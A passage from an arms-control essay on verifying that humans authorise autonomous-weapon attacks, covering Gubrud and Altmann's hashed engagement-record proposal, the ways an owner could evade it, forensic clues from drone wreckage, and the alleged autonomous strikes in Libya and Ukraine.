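Checking 149 records would raise the chance of finding a breach to 95 per cent. These figures are almost the same whether the owner carried out 5,000 attacks or 500,000. But if only one attack in 1,000 breaks the rule, checking 100 records will find a breach less than 10 per cent of the time.

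The calculation assumes that the owner recorded every attack and that every breach is visible in its record. If half of the breaches leave records that look normal, the chance of detecting a breach falls from 87 to 63 per cent. If the owner records none of its breaches, the chance is zero, however many records the treaty body checks. Investigating suspicious attacks helps, because the other side may have seen an attack that is missing from the files. The owner could reasonably want a limit on requests for these investigations, since a rival might use them to study its most successful attacks.

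An audit a year later does badly on Nitze's test, because the war may be over by then. Gubrud argues that the prospect of exposure should be enough of a deterrent. That is plausible for a government that cares about sanctions and its reputation, but much less plausible for one that expects to lose the war without autonomous weapons. The 2013 paper limits its claim to weapons aimed at people and at targets without strategic importance, and says strategic weapons may need stronger measures.

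### Cheating

Altmann says that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating. The simplest is to use a drone without a glass box. The 2013 proposal requires states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but an unregistered drone leaves no hash for anyone to collect.

Registering small drones would also be a huge task. Ukraine produced around two million in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Altmann's claim that the equipment would cost little is more convincing for large aircraft than for small drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a targeting module from $150 and says it adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, which implies a drone costing $750 to $1,500. A $100 glass box would add 7 to 13 per cent to that, and most of these drones fly only once.

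Owners can also lose records. The weapon's glass box can detect a shot independently, so a shot with no matching entry from a console is suspicious. It is harder to judge a case where the hash exists but the owner says that shelling destroyed the full record. This may be true, since control stations do get shelled. But if 5 per cent of records disappear in a war, an owner that broke the rule in 2 per cent of its attacks could make sure the records of those attacks are among the missing ones. A treaty could require owners to copy records to a second site daily and treat any record that is still missing as a breach.

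The owner might instead stage the consent. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim only for evidence that is hard to forge. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Sealing it immediately prevents the owner from filming an operator who looks careful after a complaint arrives, but not from letting the planner choose every target while a soldier presses the button on cue.

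Even without deliberate staging, automation bias can make consent meaningless. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on the machine's assessment. The engagement record can show whether unprocessed video reached the screen and for how long, which would expose an operator who approved targets after two seconds. It can't show what an operator was thinking while the video was on screen.

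A weapon that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its black box. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station calculate and store both hashes, though he says the detailed rules still need to be worked out. Both hashes would then come from the owner's control station, leaving no second source to check them against. If the link fails near the end, nobody will have a record of the last few seconds.

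### When an enemy jams the link

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links so heavily that drones often lose contact before they reach their targets. Manufacturers have responded by letting an onboard computer finish the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Another drone homes in on its target once the operator confirms the attack, even if it then loses contact, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.

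The Decoder cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that this kind of guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could then do what had previously taken eight or nine.

The glass-box scheme can cover these attacks because a human still orders them. For this to work, the console has to send its hash when the operator locks on to the target, while the link still works. But at 100 kilometres per hour the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, and she can't call off a drone that has lost contact during that time. The record also needs to show what she chose. In The Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*, a Ukrainian pilot says that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and adjusts to the target he marks. If two cars are close together, investigators would need to know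 where he put the mark and which car the software followed.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to remove the operator. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that an enemy can't jam a control link that doesn't exist or use it to locate the operator. Under Gubrud and Altmann's rule, an operator who lacks positive control over target selection and firing must refuse to use the weapon. An owner therefore couldn't excuse an autonomous attack by switching off its own radio and blaming enemy jamming. But an army that obeyed the rule would give up attacks that a less scrupulous enemy would make, and that disadvantage would grow as jamming improved.

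### Evidence the owner doesn't control

A rival can look for evidence of autonomy without access to the owner's records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests measuring how quickly a weapon reacts. If the patrol drone fired a third of a second after a truck came out from behind a building, no operator could have assessed the truck in that time. But the operator might have approved the truck as a target before it went behind the building, so investigators would also need evidence from the preceding minutes.

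The number of drones is another clue. Suppose a swarm makes 40 attacks in 60 seconds and the owner has two operators:

2 × 60 seconds ÷ 40 attacks = 3 seconds per attack

Nobody can weigh the risk to civilians in three seconds. With the 90-second minimum review discussed earlier, no operator could approve two targets within that minute, so the owner would need 40 operators for the same attack. However, two operators could have spent an hour approving 40 fixed targets and then launched all the drones together. Kallenborn notes that drones following preset satellite coordinates can also look like a coordinated swarm. Evidence that the drones changed their behaviour in response to events would count more strongly against a claim of human control. Defences that shoot down incoming shells would fail this test too, but Gubrud and Altmann would exempt them if a human supervises them and they never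 attack people on their own.

A crashed drone can provide more direct evidence. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video, and can examine the electronics. If the drone has no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy. He regards an AI chip as inconclusive, since a drone may use one to follow a target that a human chose. He thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, but it is weaker evidence now that ordinary processors can run compact recognition networks.

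A missing radio receiver doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target. Some pilots steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, and other drones fly to preset coordinates without selecting a target. Investigators therefore need to look for a cable spool and, if possible, read the software. Military drones may make the software unreadable by encrypting their data or self-destructing.

The work is also slow. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes Ukrainian researchers who take wreckage apart, trace each component to its manufacturer and work out what it does. They estimate that a countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. A finding about one drone may therefore not apply to a later one of the same type.

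### Libya

The best-known alleged autonomous attack involved the Kargu-2 drone. Kallenborn quotes a March 2021 United Nations report alleging that the drone "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The phrase is ambiguous, since a human operator can also engage someone remotely. Ismail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

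The public evidence shows that the drone could probably have attacked without an operator, but not that it did so or killed anyone that way. An engagement record from each attack might have settled the question within hours.

### Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian investigators had concluded the drone was choosing its own target (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told him this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

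The parts of that conclusion rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Who supports it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two recovered drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | Reporters photographed them, and Nvidia confirmed the model | The same computer can guide a drone to a target chosen by a human |
| The drones had no antennas for an operator's commands | Ukrainian investigators and officers | Preset coordinates would not need an antenna either |
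| About six drones flew together without transmitting | Ukrainian air-defence officials | Radio silence alone doesn't show how a drone chooses targets |
| The software listed types of target, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials who read the unencrypted computer | Outsiders depend on the officials' account of the code |
| The fatal drone was selecting a tank | Inference from the other findings | It hit the wall before it reached any target |

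Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the wreckage of the fatal drone itself does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukraine also has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons. Still, the missing antennas make remote control unlikely, and a drone that only flew to coordinates would not need a list of target types. It is reasonable to conclude that Russia was testing drones that could select targets, and one of them probably killed these three people.

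Experts who agree on all of this could still disagree about how to classify the drone. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes it as partially autonomous because humans had sent it to a particular petrol station and the software chose only the final strike point. Hindustan Times stresses that nobody had designated a target. Under the definition the experts adopted in Geneva, Russia could argue that its planners had chosen a specific group of targets. Wreckage can't resolve this dispute, which is about what the order was and what the rule means.

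Findings on the V2U, another Russian drone, differ between versions. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson computer in one, along with a mobile-phone modem that let an operator intervene during flight, according to Ukraine Front Lines' *Information from the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine after the 'dissection'*. McAuliffe reports that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. CSIS (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, citing the lack of operator-control components and the drones' behaviour in combat, including independent target selection. An investigator who had examined only the earlier version would have had good reason to doubt that conclusion.

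Cherevko (2025) reported in *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* that a Russian Shahed drone also contained a Jetson computer. The drone's description matched a model that comes with a control station and a signal relay, so the computer alone didn't show that the drone attacked without an operator.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine, too, had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. McAuliffe is more cautious about quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut, because other reports describe them as pre-programmed. A minister's statement about his own side's weapons is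 valuable evidence that they exist, but it doesn't show what happened in a particular attack.

### Recorders in cars and robots

Car makers have already solved part of the recording problem. Many cars have an event data recorder that saves speed, braking and other data from the last seconds before a crash. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to record the time whenever the system takes over, hands control back or is overridden by the driver. After a crash, investigators can use these records to tell whether the human or the software was driving.

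Crash investigators also have powers that a treaty body would lack. Police can seize a wrecked car, and a court can order its manufacturer to explain the data. A weapon's owner keeps the weapon and the full record, so the hash has to make up for the investigators' lack of access. Car recorders and the glass box share a weakness, since they only save data when a particular event triggers them. A crash recorder may save nothing about a near miss, and a glass box that reacts to gunfire would save nothing about a drone that selected a target on its own and then lost sight of it.

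In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box". It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal decisions, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. The EU's Machinery Regulation is narrower. It requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

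The warehouse robot could store its scanner's distance readings, the permit signal, the state of the relay and the software version. If the robot hit someone, investigators could quickly tell from this record whether the relay had stuck. But if a tall crate had hidden the person from the scanner, the record would show an empty aisle and a working interlock. Investigators would need another source, such as a ceiling camera, to discover that the reading was false.

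### What one record proves

If the record of the shot at 14:03 passes every check, it is good evidence that somebody with the operator's key consented to that attack before the gun fired. It doesn't show what the drone would have done if that person had refused, because a drone with a hidden autonomous mode would produce the same record whenever the mode was off.

Checking more records doesn't remove this difficulty. If the treaty body checks 300 random attacks and finds no breach, it can claim that fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks broke the rule, provided breaches show up in the records. But the owner may be saving the autonomous mode for the first day of the next war. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would also forbid states to possess weapons that can select and attack targets autonomously, and engagement records can't verify compliance with that ban.

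A record of a breach is more conclusive. If timestamps from two accurate clocks show that the gun fired without prior consent, somebody or something overrode the constraint, regardless of what the proof, the test certificate and the last inspection indicated.
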